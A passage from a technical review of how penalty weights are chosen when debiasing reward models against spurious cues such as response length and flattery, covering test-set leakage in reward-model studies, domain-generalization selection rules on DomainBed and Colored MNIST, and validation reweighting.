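| 32,000 | 76.63 | 74.54 | 85.04 | 86.20 |
| 64,000 | 76.48 | 74.70 | 85.42 | 86.83 |

The study chose a weight of 32,000 for the smaller model and 64,000 for the larger. It usefully publishes the whole table, which lets readers see how much depends on the choice. For the smaller model, the best weight depends on which of the two averages is used. For the larger one, the best weight is the highest tried, so the optimum may be higher still.

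Their main result, a rise from 83.22% to 86.83%, uses the value of $k$ that scored highest on the same benchmark. This is leakage, because the test data influenced the choice of model. Picking one of the four values at random would have given 85.4% on average, a gain of 2.2 points instead of 3.6. Three of the four values beat the ordinary reward model, so selection doesn't explain the whole gain, but the reported gain is probably somewhat too large.

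The averages also combine gains in some categories with losses in others, a trade-off a developer may not want. As $k$ rose from 0 to 64,000 in the smaller model, accuracy on difficult chat rose from 54.8% to 62.7%, but accuracy on safety fell from 83.2% to 77.4%. A refusal is, in a sense, off topic, so Lu and colleagues switch off the adjustment when the preferred response's error exceeds the rejected response's by more than 0.005, which happens in about 7% of training pairs. They also used RewardBench to choose this threshold.

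The threshold also shows how strong these settings are. At $k$ = 64,000, a difference in error of only 0.001 shifts the log-odds by 64, and log-odds of 2 already correspond to a probability of 88%. At this strength the method works almost like a filter, nearly ignoring most pairs whose preferred response is less on topic until the difference passes the threshold and ordinary training resumes. That may explain why doubling $k$ from 32,000 changes the results so little.

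In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) trained reward models to withstand the worst shift within a set distance of the training data. They tried distances from 0.1 to 1.0 and called 0.2 optimal based on its RewardBench score of 72.9%, compared with 72.3% for ordinary training.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a more restricted use of the same benchmark. The method alters neurons associated with a bias in an already trained reward model, and its strength is the number of neurons it alters. The researchers validated on 500 random examples from RewardBench. For each of five biases, they considered seven neuron counts from 50 to 5,000, and they tried 100 of the $7^5$ = 16,807 possible combinations.

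Setting aside a sample like this prevents leakage as long as the final score excludes it. But 500 examples are few for such a wide search. An accuracy of 85% measured on 500 pairs has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the best of 100 combinations could be ahead partly by chance. The researchers also used these examples to find the neurons.

Li and colleagues tried λ values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and recorded accuracy on RewardBench and a measure of bias for each. Small values left the bias in place and large ones reduced accuracy. Using both measures would have exposed the failure on IMDB, where accuracy dropped along with the bias. Developers would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a given reduction in bias, and two of them could reasonably choose different weights from the same curves.

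RewardBench's pairs come from different sources than the training set, so a good score is some evidence that a reward model works beyond its training conditions. But nobody in these studies chose RewardBench because a particular cue stops predicting the label in it. If longer responses are also more often correct there, a weak length penalty will give higher accuracy for the same reason it does on ordinary validation data.

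### One setting for two tasks

Yang and colleagues used the same coefficients for mathematics and for open-ended dialogue. Their method, CausalRM, splits the internal representation in two and trains an adversary on the irrelevant part. Its encoder produces a 128-number vector for whatever determines the reward and a 512-number vector for everything else. The final reward layer uses only the shorter vector. A decoder is trained to rebuild the original representation from both vectors, which discourages the encoder from discarding information.

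A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the adversary's error signal before it reaches the encoder, so the same training step improves the adversary and teaches the encoder to make it fail. Leaving out the adversary's own updates, the encoder minimises

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda^{c}_{\text{KL}} L^{c}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda^{nc}_{\text{KL}} L^{nc}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}} L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda_{\text{adv}} L_{\text{adv}}.$$

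$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the decoder's error, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's loss. The two KL terms limit how much information the shorter vector ($c$, for causal) and the longer one ($nc$, for non-causal) can hold. The adversarial weight is 0.05, and the other three weights are 0.001.

This design is puzzling because the adversary removes preference information from the longer vector, which the reward layer doesn't use. If length predicts the label in the training data, the adversary removes length information from that vector too, and only the shorter vector's limited capacity discourages the model from encoding length there instead. Yet the adversary helped in practice, since without it the average reward varied about four times as much across groups of responses of different lengths, and accuracy on the mathematics tests fell by 3 to 4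 points.

Using the same coefficients for both tasks counts modestly in the method's favour, because it leaves less room to fit them to each test set. With these coefficients, CausalRM was more accurate than an ordinary reward model on both tasks and more robust on a test set with a planted phrase. In their list of settings, Yang and colleagues give the values but don't explain how they chose them. If they had used only mathematics to choose them, the dialogue results would be an independent test of the coefficients.

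They do report a sensitivity analysis, in which they changed one coefficient at a time and recorded accuracy on mathematics. Results were stable for adversarial weights from 0.01 to 0.1 and worse at 0.2. Results were also stable for gradient-reversal strengths from 0.25 to 2, and for each of the other weights between 0.0001 and 0.01. The last range is doubtful for the KL weight on the shorter vector, because the same passage gives 0.01 as an extreme value at which accuracy falls.

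Two of these tests are nearly the same, because the product of the adversarial weight and the reversal strength scales the signal that reaches the encoder. With a reversal strength of 1, the stable adversarial weights give products from 0.01 to 0.1. With an adversarial weight of 0.05, the stable reversal strengths give products from 0.0125 to 0.1. This shared range is still wide, and a developer who missed the best value by a factor of two would lose little.

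Yang and colleagues compared values of λ by mean accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks, five of which are the out-of-distribution test sets in their main results. Accuracy peaks near the values they adopted. If they picked those values from this comparison, they did oracle tuning, which means choosing a weight by its score on the test distribution itself. Otherwise, the comparison shows that they chose well but doesn't help a developer without such test sets do the same.

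Plotting the two in-distribution benchmarks separately would have shown whether their accuracy peaks at the same weights as out-of-distribution accuracy. It might, since removing the adversary reduced in-distribution accuracy from 70.1% to 67.0% and reduced out-of-distribution accuracy too. Someone tuning on ordinary validation data would therefore at least have chosen the default weight over zero. The agreement could be because these test sets change the kind of problem without deliberately changing the relation between length and correctness. It would be unwise to expect the same agreement when that relation reverses.

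### Baselines at their official settings

An untuned baseline makes a new method look better, and the amount of baseline tuning differs between studies. Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with the MMD penalty and with ODIN, which gives the reward model separate outputs for quality and length. Both comparison methods require the cue to be specified. With length as the cue, accuracy on the out-of-distribution mathematics sets was 83.0% for an ordinary reward model, 83.2% for ODIN, 83.6% for the MMD penalty and 85.6% for CausalRM. CausalRM's average reward also varied least across length groups, with a standard deviation of 0.03, against 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN.

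Yang and colleagues don't give the weights for either competitor in this comparison. They say all baselines follow the official configurations, but the MMD penalty has none. Wang and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.1 to 100 for length and used different values on each of their review data sets. If the MMD penalty removed less of the length dependence than CausalRM did, the method may be worse, or its weight may just have been too low.

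A similar doubt applies to InfoRM, the information-bottleneck method of Miao and colleagues. Yang and colleagues ran it with its recommended KL weight of 0.1, while the corresponding weight in CausalRM was 0.001. Both methods compress the information behind the reward into 128 numbers, so the weights should be roughly comparable. CausalRM's accuracy reportedly fell when its weight reached 0.01, a tenth of InfoRM's. It's quite possible that InfoRM was over-compressed on this data and would have done better at a lower weight.

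This also affects the explanation of why CausalRM works. To measure the value of splitting the representation in two, Yang and colleagues report a version without the split, which scores 4 points lower on in-distribution mathematics. All of that version's figures are identical to InfoRM's, so the two seem to be the same run. If that run used InfoRM's recommended weight, the comparison changed the compression weight by a factor of 100 as well as removing the split, and the 4-point difference can't be attributed to the split alone.

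Lu and colleagues compared their method with RRM, which adds artificial pairs to the training data to break the link between cues and labels. They had to adapt RRM because it produces ties, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't handle. They kept RRM's other recommended settings but chose their own $k$ on the test benchmark. On the 9-billion-parameter model, they report 86.83% for their method and 85.93% for RRM, counting each pair equally. At $k$ = 16,000, their method would have scored 85.63%, below RRM. On the smaller model, RRM scored higher by the same measure, 75.51% to 74.54%.

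*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* used 100 search trials to tune its main method but none for the length-penalty baseline. The baseline subtracts 0.001 points per character, a figure from earlier work, so a response loses one point for every extra 1,000 characters. The effect of that deduction depends on how widely a reward model's scores are spread, yet the researchers applied it unchanged to two different reward models. Wang and colleagues used seven length deductions, which is a much better effort.

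A penalty weight seldom carries over to other data, base models or reward scales, so a baseline's official settings may not suit a new comparison. In Lu and colleagues' results, the best and worst values of $k$ differ by 3.8 points on the larger model, four times their lead over RRM. There are still reasons to use official settings. The original developers presumably chose them with care, retuning every baseline takes a lot of compute, and a rival who retunes badly can do more harm than one who leaves the settings alone. But a comparison would be fairer if each method got the same number of trials and the same selection rule.

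### Values, yardsticks and rules

| Study | Values tried | Yardstick | Stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, sycophancy | λ = 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1, 3, 5, 10 | Prompts for which all 50 responses contain the phrase | None, and no final value |
| Same study, length | λ = 0.1, 1, 3, 10, 100, each with 10, 20 and 30 bins | Win rate against the initial model | No single choice; plots all policies |
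| Same study, concepts | Reports only the values used: 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 (conditional) and 0.5, 3, 1 (unconditional) | Bias score and accuracy | None |
| Same study, discrimination | Several, not listed | Effect of demographic attributes; win rate against the ordinary reward model | None |
| Li and colleagues | λ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 | Bias measure and RewardBench accuracy | Weighs the two measures against each other |
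| Yang and colleagues | Adversarial weight 0.05, with a sensitivity analysis reaching from 0.01 to 0.2 | Mean accuracy on seven benchmarks, five of them out-of-distribution | None given with the coefficients |
| Lu and colleagues | $k$ = 4,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 | RewardBench accuracy | Best score on RewardBench |
| *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* | 50 to 5,000 neurons for each of five biases, 100 combinations | 500 examples from RewardBench | Selection on those 500 examples |

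## What did research on domain generalization find when it compared selection rules?

Researchers in image classification had to choose penalty weights before anyone applied invariance penalties to reward models. They were working on domain generalization, which means training a model on data from several sources, called domains, so that it works on a new domain. The domains might be photographs and sketches of the same objects, or X-rays from different hospitals. Developers have no data from the new domain, so they must choose the penalty weight λ, the learning rate and every other setting using the training domains.

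For years, researchers in this field chose hyperparameters in different ways, and some didn't report how. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argued that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. They built the DomainBed test suite and used it to compare three rules.

### Three rules and what they assume

**Pooled validation** is ordinary validation applied to several training domains. The developer holds back part of each (20% in DomainBed), pools these parts, and keeps the model that is most accurate on them. This rule assumes that the test data will resemble the training data.

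In **leave-one-domain-out validation**, the developer trains several models for each candidate setting, each on all the training domains but one, and measures each model's accuracy on the domain left out. The developer then picks the setting with the best average accuracy and retrains with it on all the training domains. This method assumes that the training and test domains come from the same larger population of domains, so that the differences among the training domains are representative of how the test domains will differ from them.

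**Oracle tuning** picks the model that does best on held-out data from the test domain. It assumes nothing about how the domains are related, but it requires test-domain labels, which a developer lacks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each method 20 queries, one for the final state of each candidate model, and said that even this is not a valid way to benchmark. The advantage can be modest. In *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021), three methods gained between 1.0 and 1.4 points from oracle tuning on one image collection.

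### Ordinary training was hard to beat

DomainBed compared ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the pooled training data, with eight alternatives on seven image collections. Each domain served in turn as the test domain. For every combination of method and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random settings and applied all three selection rules. They repeated the study twice with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

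Two of the alternatives are invariance penalties. The MMD penalty compares the distributions of a network's internal features between domains. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain. These are their average test accuracies over the seven collections, in per cent, from the original 2020 version of the paper:

| Training method | Pooled validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle tuning |
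|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| MMD penalty | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

Under each rule, none of the eight alternatives beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. The more elaborate source-only rule did worse than the simple one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz didn't conclude that pooled validation is the right way to tune, because no method tuned that way clearly beat ordinary training and the oracle results suggested room for improvement.

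One collection, Colored MNIST, accounts for much of the difference between rules. On the other six, ordinary training averages 69.5% with pooled validation, 68.7% with leave-one-domain-out and 70.7% with oracle tuning, and the MMD penalty scores less than half a point lower under each rule. But Colored MNIST is the closest of the seven to the problem of a reward model that relies on length, because it has a planted cue whose meaning changes. The other six have no such planted cue and mostly vary the style, angle or location of the pictures.

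### Colored MNIST

The task is to sort handwritten digits into two classes. Its designers flipped a quarter of the labels, so the shape of the digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. They also coloured every digit red or blue. Colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in the first domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the third.

A network trained on the first two domains can get 85% right by relying on colour or 75% by relying on shape, close to the figures in the earlier worked example. In the third domain, relying on colour gets 10% right, while relying on shape still gets 75%.

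The published averages hide this case because they cover all three choices of test domain. When the third domain is one of the two used for training, colour is nearly useless in the pooled data and ordinary training learns shape. The table therefore gives the average and the reversed domain separately:

| Training method | Test domain | Pooled validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
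| Ordinary | Average of three | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| IRM | Average of three | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |
| MMD penalty | Average of three | 51.8 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| Ordinary | Colour reversed | 10.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| IRM | Colour reversed | 10.1 | 10.0 | 65.2 |
| MMD penalty | Colour reversed | 10.5 | 22.8 | 50.2 |

With pooled validation, neither penalty appears to help. With oracle tuning, IRM outperforms ordinary training by almost 12 points on average and by 35 on the reversed domain. The rules chose from the same 20 settings, so the search had found IRM settings that produced models that made little use of colour, but pooled validation did not select them. Whether the penalty improves on ordinary training depends largely on the selection rule.

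Networks trained with the MMD penalty led under oracle tuning, but they scored only 50.2% on the reversed domain, about what guessing gives with two classes. They had probably stopped relying on colour without learning to use shape.

The likely reason is that this penalty doesn't target colour. The two labels are about equally common, so red and blue are about equally common in every domain. A feature that records only colour therefore has the same distribution in each domain, and the penalty on it is zero. IRM can distinguish colour from shape because only shape predicts the label equally well in both training domains.

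The search was also coarse. IRM's weight ranged from 0.1 to 100,000, so on average only three or four of the 20 settings fell within each factor of ten, and the learning rate, batch size and dropout also varied between settings. The MMD weight ranged only from 0.1 to 10. A finer or wider search might have changed the scores, but pooled validation would still have selected for accuracy on the training domains.

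### Why leaving out a domain fails when there are only two

Colored MNIST always has two training domains, so each trial model in leave-one-domain-out validation trains on only one. With one domain, the MMD penalty has no pairs of domains to sum over, and any classifier that is best in that domain satisfies IRM's condition. The trial models therefore come out much the same whatever λ is, and the rule picks λ more or less by chance. The developer then retrains on both domains with a λ whose effect nobody has tested.

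Even without this problem, the trials can favour the cue. If the reversed domain is the test domain, one trial model is trained on the domain where colour is 90% reliable and validated on the one where it is 80% reliable, and the other trial swaps the two. Relying on colour gives an average accuracy of 85%, while relying on shape gives 75%. Leaving out a domain can't show that a cue is unreliable if the cue works in all the domains the developer has.

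When the reversed domain is one of the two training domains, the rule fails in a different way. A trial model that learns colour in the 80% domain gets only 10% right in the reversed domain, and one trained on the reversed domain gets 20% right in the 80% domain. The average is 15%, while an untrained network would get about 50%, so the rule should select settings that barely train the network. This probably explains why, on the two test domains where colour is not reversed, ordinary training scored about 73% with pooled validation but only about 46% with this rule.

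Two training domains can also be too few to train the final model well. Mahajan and colleagues built a task with an easy cue and a harder but stable feature. The cue was perfectly reliable in one training domain, 10% noisy in the other, and pure noise in the test domain. Ordinary training scored 57.6%, the unconditional MMD penalty 62.9% and the conditional one 58.9%, with standard deviations of 3 to 7 points over ten runs. A method that knew which examples shared the same value of the stable feature scored 77.8%. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that a network can keep the easy cue and still satisfy the penalty by shifting how it represents it.

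### Preference data from two or three sources

A reward-model developer might have one set of preferences from crowdworkers and another from public votes. If the penalty compares rewards between the two sources, leave-one-domain-out validation can't choose its weight, because holding out one source leaves only one to train on. The length penalty that Wang and colleagues use doesn't have this problem because it compares length bins, which it can do within a single source.

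Even so, the rule is informative only if annotators' preference for the cue differs between sources. Of the three collections that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, annotators clearly leaned towards validating responses in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but hardly at all in Community Alignment. A developer who trained on one of the first two and tested on the other would find that rewarding flattery improved the held-out score. Holding out Community Alignment would be a better test, but its score would count for only a third of the average across the three held-out collections.

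With three sources, a penalty on differences between sources covers one pair in each trial and three pairs in the final model. If it sums over pairs and the sources differ by similar amounts, the penalty at the chosen λ will be about three times as strong in the final model as in the trials. Averaging over pairs would avoid this.

Sources of preference data also differ in much more than one cue. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tests reward models that score responses about images, using three preference datasets. In VLFeedback, an AI system supplied the preferences. In POVID, the rejected responses are good responses with false details inserted. In RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in a model's responses. If a reward model trained on the other two datasets did badly on POVID, it might be relying on a spurious cue, or it might never have learnt to spot inserted false details.

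A low score on a held-out source may reflect missing coverage in the training data, which a different λ wouldn't fix. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) uses UltraFeedback to test reward models trained on other preference collections. Those trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF separated preferred from rejected responses by reasonably large margins, but were less accurate than one trained on SHP. The paper attributes this to how poorly the comparisons in those two collections connect to those in UltraFeedback.

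### Choosing on an intermediate environment

A developer with one source where the cue is weaker could reserve it for validation instead of rotating through all the sources. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, tested this idea by using intensive care records to predict whether patients would die in hospital. They trained on three regions of the United States, validated on hospitals with no recorded region, and tested on the South.

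They then added a spurious cue, a copy of the true outcome with some of its values flipped. In the strongest version, the copy was right for 100%, 90% and 80% of patients in the three training regions, 50% in the validation hospitals and 10% in the South. The scores below give the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived:

| Training method | Chosen on training regions | Chosen on validation hospitals |
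|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.305 | 0.678 |
| IRM | 0.347 | 0.733 |

Changing the validation data raised both methods' scores by almost 0.4, while IRM scored about 0.05 higher than ordinary training under either rule. Ordinary training has no invariance penalty to tune, so its gain must come from other settings such as the learning rate. Both methods still scored well below the 0.87 that ordinary training reached on the records without the planted cue.

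The worked example helps explain why this choice of hospitals was so effective. The reliance on the cue, $w$, that gives the best ordinary accuracy is proportional to the average cue gap, $m$, in the validation data. Where the cue is right half the time, $m$ is zero and so is the best $w$. If the cue alone still predicted 65% of the validation labels, the best $w$ would be about 0.57, less than half the best value under training conditions, 1.25. If the cue reversed, the model chosen this way would get about 57% right, compared with 41% for the model with $w = 1.25$. A validation set can be useful even if it doesn't match the test conditions, as long as the cue is weaker in it than in training.

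The benefit was smaller when the cue was weaker. When the copy was right for 80%, 70% and 60% of patients in the training regions, IRM improved from 0.704 to 0.748 and ordinary training barely changed. With a different planted cue, noise added to the patient's recorded weight, using the validation hospitals often helped, but many of the models still did no better than chance.

On data without a planted cue, the separate validation environment didn't help. For pneumonia in chest X-rays, a model trained the ordinary way scored 0.718 when selected on data from the training hospitals and 0.697 when selected on images from a separate hospital, a difference well within the variation between runs. The unaltered intensive care records showed no real shift between regions, and Zhang and colleagues found that a penalty weight near zero gave the best test performance on them. A validation source helps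 choose λ only if it differs from the training data in the cue that matters, and coming from a different hospital doesn't guarantee that difference.

### Retests from 2025 and 2026

Studies still differ in the data they use for validation. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activity from sensors, reports that most studies in its area use pooled validation. *PEER pressure* (2025) followed earlier work in tuning its settings on the test domain, but also reports results with a validation set made by altering training images. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) describes validation on a distribution that matches neither training nor test, much like the intermediate hospitals, but validates on the test domain for Colored MNIST.

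*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) is the most direct retest of leaving out domains. Zaveri designed a selection rule on two image collections and fixed it before looking at two others. The rule takes the 16 best of 64 settings by pooled validation, then picks the one with the best leave-one-domain-out score, which is the average accuracy minus its standard deviation across domains. Over 14 new test domains, the rule beat pooled validation by 0.10 percentage points (95% interval −0.69 to 0.96), winning on five domains and losing on nine.

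In all 14 cases, the setting the rule chose had a better leave-one-domain-out score than the one pooled validation would have picked. The rule therefore found settings that looked more robust across the known domains, but that advantage seldom carried over to the new domain. On the two development collections, plain leave-one-domain-out selection averaged 2.1 points below the best available setting, and pooled validation averaged 0.9 points below. On product reviews, the only text data in the study, a related rule scored about 0.3 points lower than pooled validation.

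Zaveri notes that each trial model also trains on one domain fewer than the final model, so a setting that suits the trials may not suit the final model. The experiments don't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that known shifts predict new ones poorly. They also use only ordinary training, so they don't test whether leaving out a domain helps choose an invariance penalty.

In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) include IRM and two other penalties among their five training methods, but they choose only among saved states of a single training run. Their rule keeps every state within half a point of the best pooled accuracy, then picks the one whose predicted probabilities best fit the validation labels. Across 360 runs, the rule improved the predicted probabilities in the test domain. Accuracy rose by 0.21 points,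 with an interval from −0.06 to 0.50.

Better probabilities could matter for a reward model because policy training uses the sizes of its scores. But the selection rule also needs its accuracy requirement. When Liu and colleagues chose by calibration error alone on one collection, they ended up with the untrained network in about 95% of runs, and accuracy was around 2%. Wang and colleagues' IMDB results suggest that choosing λ by a bias score alone carries the same risk.

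They also prove that no rule using only the training domains can always pick the most accurate model. If two models disagree on some input, one possible test domain consists of that input with the first model's predicted label, and another consists of it with the second's. The training data are the same in both cases, so any rule must sometimes choose wrongly. The same argument applies to two reward models with different λ that rank some pair differently. The proof allows any test domain, so a rule can still work well if the developer knows something about the shift, such as which cue will change.

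*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) reports that the usefulness of validation also depends on how far conditions change. The researchers tested methods that produce a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, using seven engineering problems such as predicting the strength of concrete. They tuned every method on source data only, and compared how much tuning improved each method's results on validation data and on test data.

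| Test conditions | Correlation between the two improvements | Tuned settings beat the defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 0.33 | 59% of cases |
| Shifted, but overlapping with training | 0.40 | 58% |
| Little or no overlap, or a new regime | 0.04 | 49% |

Under the hardest shift, tuning on source data was no better than chance, and individual choices could help or hurt a great deal. For one method, the same kind of change made the score 60% better on one problem and more than four times worse on another. A reward model would face a comparable shift if the policy wrote answers far longer than any in the preference data.

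In most of the tests with overlapping shift, the relation between inputs and correct answers stayed the same, so the better result there is weaker evidence for cases where a cue reverses. A reversal changes that relation even if the lengths stay in the familiar range. None of these three 2026 studies varies the weight of an invariance penalty while a known cue reverses, so the older results on Colored MNIST and the hospital records are still the more direct evidence on how that weight matters under a reversal.

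### What carries over to reward models

A length penalty may still be worth trying despite the weak results for penalties on photographs and sketches. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that methods which match statistics or groups suit cues that have few dimensions and shift strongly, like colour in Colored MNIST, and that subtle shifts spread over many dimensions are much harder to handle. Length is a single number, and a stock phrase is either present or absent. A confident tone is harder to define and may be more like the difference between a photograph and a sketch.

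Reward-model penalties also usually use better information. In DomainBed, the methods use labels for which domain each image came from, but nothing identifies colour as the problem. Wang and colleagues specify which cue their penalty should remove, so it can't fail to target that cue, as the MMD penalty seems to have done with colour. The developer still has to choose the penalty's weight.

Using a large pretrained model changes these results in ways that are hard to predict. The Colored MNIST networks were small and trained from scratch, while a reward model starts from a language model pretrained on a great deal of text. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training scored 81.7% with the smaller pretrained network that Mahajan and colleagues used and 85.7% with the larger one in DomainBed. Other training details also differed, but this gap is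 about as large as the spread between selection rules on PACS, from 83.3% to 87.1%. A better starting model may therefore improve robustness as much as a better selection rule, but it doesn't correct pooled validation's bias towards a weak penalty.

Pairwise labels remove some of the distribution shifts that reduce the accuracy of image classifiers. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so if the topic or language adds the same amount to both scores, that amount cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Moving from cooking questions to legal ones may therefore do less harm than moving from photographs to sketches, although it can still change what makes an answer good. Length and flattery don't cancel, because they differ between the two responses. Validation sources for a reward model should therefore differ in how length and flattery relate to the preferred response,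 which covering a wide range of topics doesn't ensure.

Developers of reward models also often have unlabelled examples from the new conditions, which domain generalization rules out, because they can sample as many responses from the policy as they like. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) uses a small set of labelled preferences from one domain and a large set of unlabelled responses from another, and penalises the distance between the model's internal representations of the two. But as with the MMD penalty, this distance falls to zero if the representations collapse to a constant, so a small distance doesn't show that the penalty's weight is right.

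## Can the weight be chosen from the training preferences alone?

The training preferences alone can guide the choice to some extent. If a developer has measured the cue, held-out training preferences can show whether a candidate reward model still depends on it. The developer can discard the candidates that clearly do and keep the most accurate of the rest. A theorem by Veitch and colleagues supports this procedure. The procedure's main weakness is statistical, because a few hundred validation pairs are often too few to distinguish a model that ignores the cue from one that still uses it a little.

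### When training accuracy is a fair guide

The theorem compares training conditions with target conditions that are "causally compatible". This means that the same causal process produces the data in both and each label is equally common in both. Only the non-causal link between cue and label may differ, because a hidden common cause has a different distribution or because someone selected the examples differently. Among all the predictors that are counterfactually invariant to the cue, take the one with the lowest expected loss in training conditions. The theorem states that it also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor in the target conditions, if the loss is squared error or cross-entropy (which includes the Bradley-Terry loss) and one of these conditions holds:

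- The label causes the text.
- The text causes the label, and the link between cue and label is purely spurious and comes only from selection.
- The text causes the label, the link is purely spurious and comes only from a hidden common cause, and the effects of that cause and of the legitimate part of the text on the label simply add up.

Validation accuracy can compare invariant models with each other, but it can't fairly compare an invariant model with one that uses the cue. In the worked example, where the score difference is $q + w\,s$, a model with $w = 0$ ranks 75% of pairs correctly however the cue behaves. Another invariant model that measured quality less well might get 70% everywhere, so ordinary validation would rank the two correctly. But a model with $w = 1.25$ gets 86% in validation and 41% once the cue reverses.

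Preference pairs meet the requirement of equally common labels if the developer shuffles the order of the responses, because the first one then wins half the time under any conditions. The additivity condition is harder to meet because, in the Bradley-Terry model, effects add in the log-odds but not in the probability. One extra point of quality raises the chance of winning from 50% to 73% when nothing else separates the responses, but only from 88% to 95% when something else already contributes two points. The theorem therefore gives no strict guarantee when annotators react to the text and a hidden common cause also affects their choice.

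### Testing for dependence before comparing accuracy

Makar and colleagues follow this logic in the cross-validation procedure they use to choose the penalty weight and kernel width for their image classifiers. They were concerned that a network can overfit the penalty, matching the groups on training images but not on new ones, so they calculate the MMD on each validation fold and use a t-test to check whether the values differ from zero. They discard every model with a p-value below 0.05, then pick the best performer among those left.

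Makar and colleagues compared the two-step rule with ordinary cross-validation on the water-bird images, using the same training methods for both. The two-step rule chose more robust models, although reweighting the penalty during training made a bigger difference. The chest X-ray results are less informative about the rule, because Makar and colleagues used it to choose the penalised model but used ordinary accuracy to choose the unpenalised one. Some of the penalty's apparent gain of 0.06 once the association was gone may therefore come from the selection rule.

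Some evidence also suggests that held-out dependence is worth measuring. Veitch and colleagues trained many classifiers on product reviews, then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the text. Classifiers changed their predictions less if they had a lower MMD, measured in the form that matched the causal structure.

However, the t-test can reject a perfectly invariant model if the validation step uses the same simple MMD estimate that Makar and colleagues minimise in training. That estimate is biased upwards, and the test compares it with zero. A permutation test avoids this problem. The developer repeatedly shuffles the cue values among examples with the same label, recalculates the MMD each time, and checks whether the original value is unusually large compared with the shuffled ones.

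Like the penalty, the test must match the way the cue and the label became associated. In the worked example, quality and the cue are independent given the label. For a reward model that scores quality alone, the differences in score and cue are therefore uncorrelated if the developer computes every difference as preferred minus rejected. If the developer took the differences in random order, the correlation would be 0.36, because both differences tend to favour the preferred response.

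Suppose that quality and length are unrelated, and that annotators reward both equally, with a random error that varies as much as either. If the responses in each pair are subtracted in random order, the differences in quality and length have zero correlation. If the rejected response is always subtracted from the preferred one, the correlation is about −0.27, because a response that won despite being shorter was usually better. With 200 pairs, a test that wrongly used these preferred-minus-rejected differences would nearly always reject a model that ignores length.

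### Reweighting the validation pairs

Comparing the surviving models by ordinary accuracy will still favour whichever uses the cue most. Reweighting the validation pairs so that cue and label become independent removes this advantage. Makar and colleagues use the same weights in training. They prove that, when the label causes the input, the best predictor in the reweighted population uses only the part of the input that carries information from the label. This predictor is also the best of those whose loss stays the same when the association between cue and label changes.

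If annotators preferred the longer response in 80% of pairs, each of those pairs gets a weight of 0.625 and each of the others gets 2.5. The result is noisier because it depends heavily on the rarer pairs. By the usual approximation, 1,000 reweighted pairs are worth about 640 ordinary ones. At 90% they are worth 360, and at 95% only 190.

These weights depend only on which response is longer, so they leave some of the bias. In the worked example, the average length gap is 1.19 when the preferred response is longer but only 0.56 when it is shorter. After reweighting, the preferred response is still longer by 0.32 on average, and accuracy is highest at $w$ = 0.38, which is much closer to zero than 1.25. Weights based on the exact length gap would bring the best $w$ to zero, but 1,000 pairs would then be equivalent to only about 200.

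Reweighting also requires every combination of cue and label to occur in the data. If no annotator preferred an answer that was 500 words shorter than the other answer, reweighting cannot show how a reward model ranks such pairs.

The clearest evidence for balancing comes from Li and colleagues, who matched face photographs by cue. They did the same with Colored MNIST, where they first trained a network to infer the cue from differences between the training domains. These are their accuracies, in per cent, when colour reverses. Risk extrapolation is a method that penalises differences in loss between domains:

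| Training method | Ordinary validation | Balanced validation | Balanced training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.0 | 30.7 | 69.7 |
| IRM | 10.2 | 40.1 | 67.6 |
| Risk extrapolation | 10.2 | 49.9 | 68.3 |

Balanced validation changed accuracy on the two unreversed domains by less than 1.5 points. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's separate search, oracle tuning reached 30.0% accuracy on the reversed domain with ordinary training and 65.2% with IRM. Balanced validation therefore seems to have achieved about the best accuracy possible with ordinary training, and a little over half of the possible gain from IRM.

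But balancing the training data as well helped far more, and with both sets balanced, ordinary training did slightly better than either penalty. A developer who knows the cue well enough to balance the validation pairs can usually balance the training pairs too, and should probably try that before searching over λ. Balancing is easier for length than it was for Li and colleagues, because the developer can match pairs on length directly.

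### How much reliance a test can miss

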